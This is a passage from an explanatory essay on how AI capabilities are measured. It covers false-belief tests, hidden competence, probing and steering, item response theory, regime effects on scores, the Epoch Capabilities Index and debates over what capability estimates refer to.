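| 13 billion | thinks | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| 13 billion | goes | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 32 billion | thinks | 98% | 65% | 33 points |
| 32 billion | goes | 83% | 25% | 58 points |

After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose the old place most of the time whatever the character had seen, so its 94% score on false-belief items mostly reflects a bias towards that answer. With "goes", its answers depended much more on whether the character had seen the move, even though its false-belief score was only 54%, which looks like guessing. False-belief items alone are therefore a misleading guide to which wording makes this model track beliefs better.

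The true-belief items reveal the problem because they change a relevant fact and show whether the answer changes too, much like Harding and Sharadin's test for trying.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the leaning comes from how people use the verb "think". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" often doubts it or knows it to be false, since they would otherwise say "knows". The word is therefore a clue that the belief may be false, and they note that a study by Trott and colleagues found a similar effect of such verbs on people. They think the wording and familiar story patterns interact with the models' reasoning about beliefs, sometimes helping and sometimes hindering it, and they don't conclude that the models lack the ability to reason this way.

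The 58-point difference for the largest model supports that reading. So does wider evidence from Trott and colleagues, which *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) summarises, that sensitivity to what characters know increases with model size across 41 models with published weights. The exact stories were absent from the OLMo 2 data, but a looser form of contamination remains possible because they closely follow a famous format, which a model could have learned. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose testing this by training a model on text without the classic stories.

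### Failing despite the capability

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly. When a model passes, researchers check whether it used a shortcut, but when it fails, they tend to conclude that it lacks the capability. Leaving aside deliberate failure, Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways a competent model can fail: auxiliary task demands, limits on computation and mechanistic interference.

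An *auxiliary task demand* is something a test requires besides the skill it is meant to measure. Firestone gives the example of image classifiers, which confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can't answer "stripes on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. Part of the apparent failure of vision came from the answer format.

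With language models, the best-studied demand of this kind is having to answer a question about language. A tester can avoid the question, because an ordinary language model already assigns a probability to every sentence. It is the product of the probabilities of the words, each given the words before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A tester can check whether a model has learned English subject-verb agreement by comparing the probabilities it gives to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model succeeds if it gives the first a higher probability. The tester can instead show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is better. To answer, the model also has to follow the instruction, compare two quoted sentences and connect the better one with its number.

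*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared prompting a model with reading its probabilities directly. It tested six models, three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series and three from the smaller Flan-T5 family, using three ways of asking and four tasks that ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the better of two sentences. The probabilities generally gave results at least as good as the prompted answers. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from plain next-word prediction.

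In the word-prediction task, Hu and Levy asked the models which word was most likely to come next. A model's own probabilities contain its answer, but its response to the question could still differ from them. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on such prompts does not prove that a model lacks the relevant piece of grammar.

Hu and Frank (2024) made a similar comparison in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. In Millière and Rathkopf's summary, measuring probabilities often gave better results across model sizes than asking for explicit judgements, which added a demand unrelated to grammar. If that demand hinders small models more, as the title suggests, a test that uses questions will exaggerate how much grammatical ability improves with model size.

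These experiments are now old, and current models follow instructions much better, so this demand probably hinders them less. Scores based on probabilities can also depend on wording. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used probabilities throughout, and a change of wording moved the 13-billion-parameter model's false-belief score from 54% to 94%. Outsiders often can't get the probabilities they need. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

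Comparisons between models and people can mislead when the two face different task demands. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences where a verb has to agree with a distant subject across several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the sentences with no introduction. When given a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced. Millière and Rathkopf attribute the original gap to unequal task demands rather than to a lack of grammatical ability in the models.

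A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. An ordinary language model does a limited amount of computation before each token, which is one reason a chain of thought helps with long calculations.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat an internal stage of processing many times before it produces a word, so it can compute more without writing more. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it handled a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because "the ___ were too big". The model ranked "jars" higher for the blank after a few repetitions, but ranked "glow sticks" higher after more. The weights and the sentence stayed the same, so the early error reflects the small number of repetitions. A user limited to that number will still get the wrong word.

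*Mechanistic interference* happens when one process in a network disrupts another. Nanda and colleagues found an example in 2022 in networks learning modular addition. These networks memorise answers from the training set and also form a general method. The memorised answers interfere with performance on new sums until a later stage of training removes them. Until then, the network does badly on the test even though it contains a working method, and a tester who saw only its answers could easily conclude that it had only memorised. Zhong and colleagues later found that even fully trained networks can run several methods at once, and a cruder one may spoil the results of a better one.

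### If the weights are open to inspection

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can read every number in the network and record every intermediate result. None of this is private in the way another person's thoughts might be, so it may seem wrong to describe a machine's competence as hidden.

For the modular-addition networks, this objection is largely right, because researchers could identify the method by looking inside. But having all the numbers in a large model doesn't make it easy to work out what the model would do on untried inputs. Inspection gives researchers another kind of evidence, which they still have to interpret.

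Researchers can inspect a model with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes on the way to an output. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) gave matched pairs of good and bad sentences to six versions of Llama and Qwen models, then trained a probe on the activations at each sentence's last token to distinguish the good sentences from the bad. On syntax, the probes scored 97%. When the researchers asked the models which sentence was better, the score was 56.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

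A probe can sometimes do well by exploiting quirks of the data. To allow for this, He and colleagues also trained one on random numbers, with a fixed set assigned to each sentence, and adjusted the score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{probe score} \times \left(1 + \frac{0.5 - \text{random score}}{0.5}\right)$$

The probe's real score stays the same if the probe gets 0.5 on random numbers, which is chance, and falls by a fifth if it gets 0.6.

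He and colleagues go too far in treating the result as a reliable measure of linguistic competence. The probe learned from labelled examples of good and bad sentences, while the model had to answer without any, so some of the gap between 97% and 56.1% may reflect what the probe learned. A powerful enough classifier could also tell whether a sentence is grammatical from the text alone. He and colleagues used a simple one, which makes the result more impressive, but even a perfect score would only establish that the activations differ in a regular way between good and bad sentences, and the model might never use that difference.

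Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out what else would need to be true. Information here means *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Almost everything carries some information about almost everything else. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who uses the map to find a street is using the information about streets, but a person can also use the map without using either kind of information, for example to mop up milk.

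Yetman holds that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Researchers can test for this by changing the state and checking whether the behaviour changes as the state's supposed content predicts.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried this kind of intervention on the instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They recorded its activations for matched stories that differed only in whether the last sentence used "thinks", and averaged the differences to get a vector, which they call a *think vector*. For each story, they built the vector from the other 11 so that it couldn't contain that story's details. Then they added the vector to the model's activations or subtracted it from them while the model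 processed a test item.

Adding the vector to false-belief items that did not use "thinks" raised accuracy, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. On true-belief items without the word, the effects were reversed. This is good evidence that the internal difference between the wordings affects the model's answers, which a probe alone could not establish. However, adding the vector to false-belief items that already used "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because it was redundant. The experiment also provides little evidence of how well the model tracks beliefs, because the vector captures the effect of a wording.

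Firestone argues that internal evidence works best alongside behavioural tests. Researchers once compared a network's internal representations of *adversarial images*, pictures altered to fool it, with human perception and found the two "at odds". The finding was true but didn't explain why they differed. Much of the later progress came from experiments on what people and machines did with the images.

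### When hidden competence becomes an excuse

The opposite objection is that treating capability as latent makes claims about it impossible to refute, because their defenders can blame any failure on the prompt, the budget or some interference inside the network.

The worry is easier to assess with a little probability. Let $C$ mean that the model has the capability and $F$ that it fails the test. Then the odds after the test are

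$$\frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(\text{not } C \mid F)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability, and that it would fail a test 10% of the time if it had the capability and 90% of the time if it didn't. A failure then makes the odds nine to one against the capability. But if a confusing prompt would make even a capable model fail 80% of the time, the odds are only nine to eight against. A real interfering factor therefore weakens the evidence from a failure, but anyone can suggest a possible one after seeing the result.

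*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that a failure is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if no equally good explanation is consistent with the model having it. A good explanation should make a prediction that could turn out false. If a proposed factor caused the failure, removing it while leaving the rest of the task unchanged should improve performance.

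Psychologists have used this approach on babies and chimpanzees, with different results. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. One explanation is that they understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. If so, they should react to impossible events when they don't have to handle anything, and Firestone recounts that babies do stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, and one explanation was that they have the wrong vocal tract. If so, they should be able to learn a sign language. Researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. The prediction was wrong, which strengthened the case against a chimpanzee's capacity for language.

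A dispute about analogies shows how the same standard applies to language models. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models did at least as well as the average person on several kinds of new analogy. In one kind, ABC changes to ABE, and the model must change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

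If the reply is right, the models should do much better on the shuffled alphabet when an interpreter does the counting. They should also do well, even without the interpreter, on shuffled problems that need no counting. If they failed both tests, the counting explanation would be hard to defend. The aid must remove only the need to count. An interpreter that reports positions meets this condition because the model still has to work out the analogy, which it would not have to do if a hint included the new letter.

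Experiments can't settle every part of the dispute. For Millière and Rathkopf, a demand counts as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the skill. Testers can measure whether a demand lowers performance, but whether it is separate from the skill depends on what they mean by analogical reasoning. People solving these puzzles also have to keep track of how many letters to move along, so this counting may be part of the skill.

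A failure can also have competing explanations. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", which Grzankowski and colleagues attribute to how models receive text. A model may get the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. If so, it should do better when the letters arrive separately. But if models are as bad at counting in general as Webb and colleagues suggest, separating the letters won't be enough. Testing the same model on separated letters and on lists of whole words would help distinguish the two explanations.

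Sometimes a missing capability is the only plausible explanation for a failure. Kim and colleagues trained nine *convolutional networks*, a standard type of image classifier, on simple drawings of shapes. The networks learned to detect whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when the task was to detect whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

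Firestone considers whether something superficial could explain the networks' failure. Poor image quality is an unlikely cause, because Kim and colleagues ruled it out. People and networks answer in the same format, choosing between only two labels. The task isn't peculiarly human either, since ducklings, pigeons and insects manage similar ones. Firestone concludes that the networks probably do lack the capacity, but allows that another test might reveal it.

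Kim and colleagues concluded more broadly that *feedforward* networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, are fundamentally unable to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. That finding weakens the general claim, but the nine feedforward networks that Kim and colleagues trained still failed.

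## Capability as a latent variable in a statistical model

Few test results are as clear-cut as the failure of those nine networks. More often, one model scores 70% on an easy benchmark, another scores 40% on a harder one, and someone wants to know which is more capable. Educational testers had the same problem with pupils who sat different exams. They wrote an equation relating each answer to the pupil's ability, which can't be observed directly, and used the answers to estimate it. Researchers now do this with AI models, but the standard equations have no term for the elicitation regime.

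### A true score plus an error

*Classical test theory*, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats an observed score $\phi$ as the sum of a *true score* $\theta$ and a random error $\epsilon$:

$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

The error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score. Nearly all AI evaluations rely on this model, as Jo and Wilson point out, although evaluators rarely say so. Reporting average accuracy treats every question as an equally informative, noisy measurement of the same quantity.

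A test-taker's "true score" is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the same test under the same conditions, which is less than the name suggests. If a confusing prompt lowers a model's score by 20 points on every repetition, its true score is also 20 points lower, and the error still averages zero. The true score is therefore a regime-relative capability.

Testers describe how noisy a test is by its *reliability*, the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores:

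$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi)}$$

Suppose the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The reliability is then 100/104, or 0.96, which is very high. It would still be 0.96 if the prompt lowered every model's score by 20 points, because reliability only measures whether repeating the test would give similar results.

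Classical theory also can't compare scores from different tests. Getting 70% of sums right is more impressive if the sums involve carrying, but the equation can't be used to convert a score on easy sums into a score on hard ones.

### Ability and difficulty

*Item response theory* (IRT) supplies the exchange rate by giving each question, or *item*, its own difficulty. In the simplest version,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

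where $\theta$ now stands for the test-taker's ability and $b$ for the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With an ability one unit higher it succeeds 73% of the time, with two units 88%, and with one unit less than the difficulty 27%.

The tester starts out knowing neither the abilities nor the difficulties. A program estimates both from a table of passes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each item, by finding the values that make the table most probable. Items that most models fail get high difficulties, and models that pass difficult items get high abilities. Since only the difference $\theta - b$ matters, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so researchers have to choose where to put zero. Jo and Wilson do this by assuming that abilities in their group of models have a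 mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above that group's average, and the same model would get a different number in a different group of models.

An item is most informative about a model when its difficulty matches the model's ability. In this version of IRT, the information an item provides is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when ability equals difficulty, about 0.10 when ability is two units higher, and about 0.02 when it is four units higher. So a benchmark on which a model scores 98% gives only a rough estimate of its ability. Test designers use the same formula to reduce the number of questions. Jo and Wilson's adaptive test always presents the most informative remaining item and stops once further items would barely reduce the uncertainty.

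Many versions also give each item a *discrimination*, a number that multiplies $\theta - b$ and sets how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Two models can then have the same accuracy but different abilities. For example, if three items have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, a model that fails only the first has a most probable ability of 1.35, while a model that fails only the last has one of −0.19. Under this equation, failing the sharpest item is strong evidence of low ability, which is reasonable if the discriminations are accurate.

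### Independence between answers

The calculation also requires *local independence*. Among test-takers of the same ability, passing one item must make passing another neither more nor less likely:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid \theta)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the model passes item $i$ and 0 if it fails. Among models of differing ability, passes on different items are associated, because more able models pass more items of every kind. Under local independence, ability accounts for all of that association.

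If the independence assumption is false, the program counts the same evidence several times. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 items correctly. If its answers are independent, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points. But if the items come in ten sets of ten, each set about one passage of text, and the model gets each set either all right or all wrong, there are only ten independent answers and the standard error is about 16 points.

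Testers can detect some regime effects because they break local independence. If a harness cuts off long replies, a model fails all the items that need them, so those failures cluster for a reason other than ability. Testers can't detect a regime that makes every item harder by the same amount this way, because the answers are still independent given ability and the program only reports a lower ability.

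### One score, two explanations

Adding a regime effect $r$ to the equation makes the problem plain:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta + r - b)}}$$

Suppose model A has an ability of 1 and is tested in a plain regime where $r = 0$, while model B has an ability of 0 but is tested with a better harness that gives $r = 1$. On an item with $b = 0$, both succeed 73% of the time. Their success rates would also match on any other item, so adding items would not help tell them apart. Ability and regime affect the answers only through their sum, $\theta + r$. The results therefore fit equally well whether A is the abler model or the two are equally able and were tested in equally good regimes. Statisticians say that $\theta$ is not *identified*.

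The remedy is to test both models under both regimes:

| | Plain regime | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A ($\theta = 1$) | 73% | 88% |
| Model B ($\theta = 0$) | 50% | 73% |

The comparison is simplest in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of $P/(1-P)$, which in this model equals $\theta + r - b$. A is ahead of B by 1 in both columns, so the tester can recover the difference in ability, but not either model's absolute level. The harness raises both models' log-odds by the same amount, but it adds 23 percentage points to B's success rate and 15 to A's because the curve flattens near 100%.

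All this works because the two effects add. Suppose instead that the better harness does nothing for A and raises B by 2:

| | Plain regime | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 73% |
| Model B | 50% | 88% |

Model A scores higher in one regime and model B in the other, so a tester can say which is more capable only by specifying a regime or deciding how to weigh the two. The tester can detect this reversal with four scores, one for each model in each regime, which are enough to check whether the effects of model and regime add. Running each model in only one regime would not have revealed it.

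GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a useful check on additivity because reasoning effort seemed to help far more under the Standard harness than under the Provider Adapter. Going from no effort to maximum effort adds 1.13 to the log-odds under Standard and 0.88 under the Provider Adapter, so most of the discrepancy is a ceiling effect. Additivity fits other steps less well. Going from no effort to low effort lowers Astra's log-odds by 0.94 under one harness and raises them by 0.51 under the other. The comparison is rough because ARC Prize ran each setting once and its scores reward efficiency as well as success, but it does suggest checking log-odds before concluding that a regime favours one model over another.

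### Different wordings of one question

Wording is one part of the test regime that researchers can easily vary. Classical test theory would treat the effects of wording as random error. Jo and Wilson accept this as fairly reasonable for people but not for models, whose results shift systematically. The same people or software usually word a whole benchmark, so any quirks are likely to recur throughout the test instead of cancelling out.

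Without its terms for settings and context, Jo and Wilson's equation becomes $\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$, which has the same identification problem as the two-model example. If $\theta_i$ is 0.1 higher and $s$ is 0.1 lower for every wording, the predictions stay the same. They assume that $s$ averages zero over the natural wordings, which leaves only one value of $\theta_i$ consistent with the data.

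In practice, testers cannot sample from all the natural ways of asking a question, so they use rewordings they have written or generated. Jo and Wilson prove that the average score then approaches $\theta_i + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the average shift over the kind of rewording used. Adding more rewordings of that kind reduces random error but does not change $\delta_i$. Even with perfect sampling, the result would be an average over wordings, which does not measure what a model can do with its best prompt.

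Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models, of 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks such as finding a rhyme and spotting sarcasm, with 20 rewordings of each question. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on the model. On the rhyming task, it was below the average for one Llama model and above it for a Qwen and a Gemma model. On a task about judging causes, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model beat the 4-billion-parameter version on the original wording but scored lower on average over the rewordings. This resembles the second table above, in which the regime favours one model.

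In a trial with the larger models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the effect was smaller, roughly 0 to 8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. Those models are also no longer current, so the size of the shifts matters less than the finding that they don't behave like random error.

Jo and Wilson then fitted several statistical models to the same answers. Average accuracy and IRT mostly ranked the seven models alike, with IRT using fewer questions. However, one Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm. Jo and Wilson attribute this to the category questions being harder, so that the same accuracy implied more ability. Because difficulty was defined by only seven models, "harder" means little more than that the others in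 the group got them wrong. This one model's results on two tasks show that accuracy and estimated ability are different quantities, but not how often they diverge.

A *cognitive diagnostic model* represents several separate skills, and the researcher decides in advance which of them each question requires. A test-taker with all the required skills usually succeeds but may slip, and one without them usually fails but may guess right. In Jo and Wilson's version, poor film recommendations counted as evidence of low social reasoning because the model contained no other explanation for them. When they switched to a network of skills that included world knowledge, the same answers produced markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

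### Construct validity

Either estimate deserves the name "social reasoning" only if it has *construct validity*, meaning that it reflects what it is meant to measure. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a demanding standard, by which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. An addition test that actually measures how well models follow formatting instructions fails the second condition, however reliable it is.

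*Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2017) points out that "this test measures that attribute" means different things under different theories of measurement. In classical theory every test has a true score by definition, so having one doesn't show that the test measures a capability. A latent variable model makes the stronger assumption that performance on many different items is due to the same ability, which could be false.

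Using many tests can improve validity. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark, and that many imperfect benchmarks should together give a better estimate of that ability by the law of large numbers. Combining benchmarks reduces the error from flaws that vary between them, such as mistakes in an answer key, but not the error from flaws they share. If every score comes from a harness that suits one developer's models, adding more scores makes the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

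### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a pooled estimate of this kind called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which puts whole benchmarks in the place of individual items:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that serves as the discrimination parameter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points of capability. The same increase on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21, takes only about 13.

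The index can compare models that have no benchmark in common. An early model scores near zero on every hard benchmark and a recent one scores near 100% on every easy one, so there may be no single test that usefully separates them. But if other models have taken both kinds of benchmark, Epoch can use their scores to estimate how much harder one kind is than the other, and so place the early and recent models on the same scale. As in IRT generally, the scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

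Epoch AI uses 59 benchmarks and reports the index for 264 models, according to its *Included benchmarks*. It runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from public leaderboards and developers' reports. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that these outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for different models.

The formula has no term for such differences, so they distort the estimates of capability or difficulty, or remain as prediction error. If one developer's harness lifts its model by the equivalent of five index points on every benchmark, the model's estimated capability comes out five points too high. If a benchmark's standard harness handicaps every model equally, the benchmark appears more difficult than it is. Only an effect limited to one model on one benchmark can be noticed from the fit, as an unusually large gap between the predicted and actual scores.

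Epoch keeps each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. It says it does this to capture the upper end of what a model can do, so the index is closer to a best-regime capability than to an average. However, models are not all tested in the same settings, and a model tested in five has five chances to get a lucky score. If its real success rate is 60% in all five and the benchmark has 100 questions, its best score will average about 66%. At ARC-AGI's slope, that increase would raise the model's index by a little over one point if there were no other benchmarks.

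The choice of settings to include can matter much more. ARC-AGI-3 is not among the 59 benchmarks, but if it had a slope of 0.21, Astra's headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% would imply capabilities about 30 points apart, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Other benchmarks in the fit would dilute the effect but would not show which score was the right one to use.

Despite these problems, a single number captures much of the variation in model performance. Ho and colleagues found that, for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted values explained on average 71% of the variation in actual scores, though the fit had already used those scores. In a stronger check, they compared their estimates with *time horizons*, which measure a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of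 the time horizon, against a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Epoch now includes time horizons in the index, so they can't serve as an independent check on the current version.

The exceptions followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a software-engineering benchmark and worse on one that involved identifying places from images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Ho and colleagues also note that, because the method uses whole benchmarks, splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the underlying answers would be the same.

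### Estimating from the demands of the task

IRT infers an item's difficulty from test-takers' results, so the capability estimate for one model depends on which other models took the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced an alternative, also described by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, that gets the difficulty from the item itself. Researchers write a rubric for each capability that describes each level of demand, and a language model applies the rubric to thousands of benchmark questions. The researchers then estimate a model's capability from how its success rate changes as the demand rises.

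In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare measuring a model's capability to measuring a high jumper's. Knowing that an athlete clears bars up to two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85% of their jumps, if you don't know how high the bar was. They rate how much each test item demands of 18 capabilities, including working memory and the understanding of other minds, on a scale from 0 to 5. If a model succeeded on 80% of items at level 3 of some capability and 40% at level 4, a straight line between the two would reach 50% at level 3.75.

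This estimate doesn't depend on how other models did. It also allows predictions about new tasks, because the annotator can rate a task before any model attempts it. Both the estimate and the predictions depend heavily on the rubrics. Prunty and colleagues chose their levels partly by how many people could meet the demand, so that most adults could meet level 1 and only a small minority level 5. Different things may be hard for models. For instance, counting the letters in "strawberry" is easy for an adult but has often defeated models. If a rubric missed the source of a model's difficulty, the model's success rate would fall irregularly with the rated level or not at all, so the results provide some check on the rubrics.

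Prunty and colleagues use a language model to rate the difficulty of questions for language models, which may also seem circular. They reply that the annotator only applies criteria that human experts wrote, and that earlier work established good agreement between such annotators and experts. They also confirmed that their procedure could recover the profiles of simulated test-takers. That is a sensible check of the calculation, but it can't show that real models have abilities arranged in this way.

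Annotation determines an item's difficulty but does not correct for the regime effect. If a better harness raised the model's success rate at level 4 from 40% to 60%, the same method would place its capability above 4, even though its weights had not changed.

### What the estimated quantity is

Even if the statistical analysis goes well and gives an ability estimate of 1.35 with narrow error bars, there is still disagreement over what the number refers to.

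An operationalist would say that "capability" refers only to the result of a procedure. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a scientific concept means no more than the operations used to measure it, so length measured with a rod and length measured with light are strictly two concepts. Applied to AI, "capability on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness" and "capability on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter" would be two quantities, and no further fact would settle which is Astra's real capability.

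Operationalism, which defines a capability by the procedure used to test it, has the advantage of making that procedure part of every claim. The strongest evidence for it would be models often changing rank when the harness or the wording changed, since comparing them without naming a procedure would then be pointless. The drawback is that an operationalist can't say that a test measures a capability badly, since the test defines what it measures. Operationalism alone also gives no reason to expect a result to carry over to a slightly different procedure, though results often do, as the agreement between benchmarks in Epoch's index shows.

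On a second view, the estimate is a summary worth keeping as long as it predicts well. Ho and colleagues come close to this view. They say that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do, but they defend the assumption of a single number by pointing to its simplicity and results. Accurate forecasts on benchmarks left out of the fit would support the predictive view. A good summary should also predict better than measures that are easier to obtain, such as a model's size.

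Kearns finds that standard latent variable methods, applied to language models, tend to extract something close to the parameter count, so the variable they extract may reflect size rather than capability. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities then influence scores with some measurement error. He reports that, on data from a public leaderboard, this model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that ignored measurement error. But a summary of scores can predict well only while the patterns behind it last. An index built on all-round models could fail without warning if developers began to train models for narrower purposes.

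A realist holds that ability exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that it causes the scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2003, roughly, that the ordinary use of latent variables makes little sense without this view. Researchers speak of estimating an ability, and of estimates being wrong, which implies that the ability has a true value. They also treat different questions as measuring the same ability, which would be a strange coincidence if each question defined its own.

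In *What is causal about individual differences?*, a reply to a critic, Borsboom (2017) defends the 2003 paper's position that standard models concern differences between individuals. GPT-5 may score higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it has more of some ability, but it doesn't follow that a quantity inside GPT-5 produces its answer to a particular sum. To establish that, researchers would need the sort of internal evidence they have for small networks that do modular addition.

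### Why correlated scores do not prove a single cause

The usual evidence for a general ability is that scores on different tests rise and fall together. Charles Spearman noticed this in people in 1904 and proposed a single factor, general intelligence, to explain it. AI models show the same pattern. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and the figure was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79).

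Some of the correlation between scores on different tasks comes from mixing old and new models in one sample. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so such a sample will show high correlations even between skills that have little to do with each other.

A deeper difficulty is that separate skills can become correlated by helping each other. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this *mutualism* model for human intelligence in 2006. A child with a good memory learns more words, for instance, and knowing more words makes things easier to remember. Each skill $x_i$ grows towards a limit of its own, $K_i$, plus whatever the other skills contribute, so that in the long run

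$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the strength of the help that skill $j$ gives to skill $i$. With two skills and $M = 0.5$ in both directions, the skills have a correlation of 0.8 across a population, even if their limits are completely uncorrelated and equally varied. A statistical model with one general factor would fit those scores very well, and there would be no such factor.

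AI developers could also produce the correlation by improving many abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, where developers separately improve many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The post finds that one weighted sum of the scores, their first *principal component*, captures about half of the variation between models. But the analyst computes this component from the scores, so it can't by itself be evidence of what caused them.

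The explanations come apart when someone changes one skill on purpose. With the two-skill example, in which the skills are coding and mathematics and training raises the limit of one of them by 1, they predict:

| Explanation | Train on coding | Train on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Both rise in a fixed ratio | Both rise in the same ratio |
| Mutualism | Coding +1.33, mathematics +0.67 | Coding +0.67, mathematics +1.33 |
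| Separate skills | Only coding rises | Only mathematics rises |

Researchers can run this experiment more easily on AI models than on children, because they can copy a model and train each copy differently. If gains spread to untrained tasks in the same proportions whatever the training, that would be good evidence that general ability is a real property of the models. Gains limited to the trained tasks would favour treating the general factor as a summary of developers' priorities. The results may well be mixed, because training on coding could improve general ability and also teach skills that are useful only for coding.

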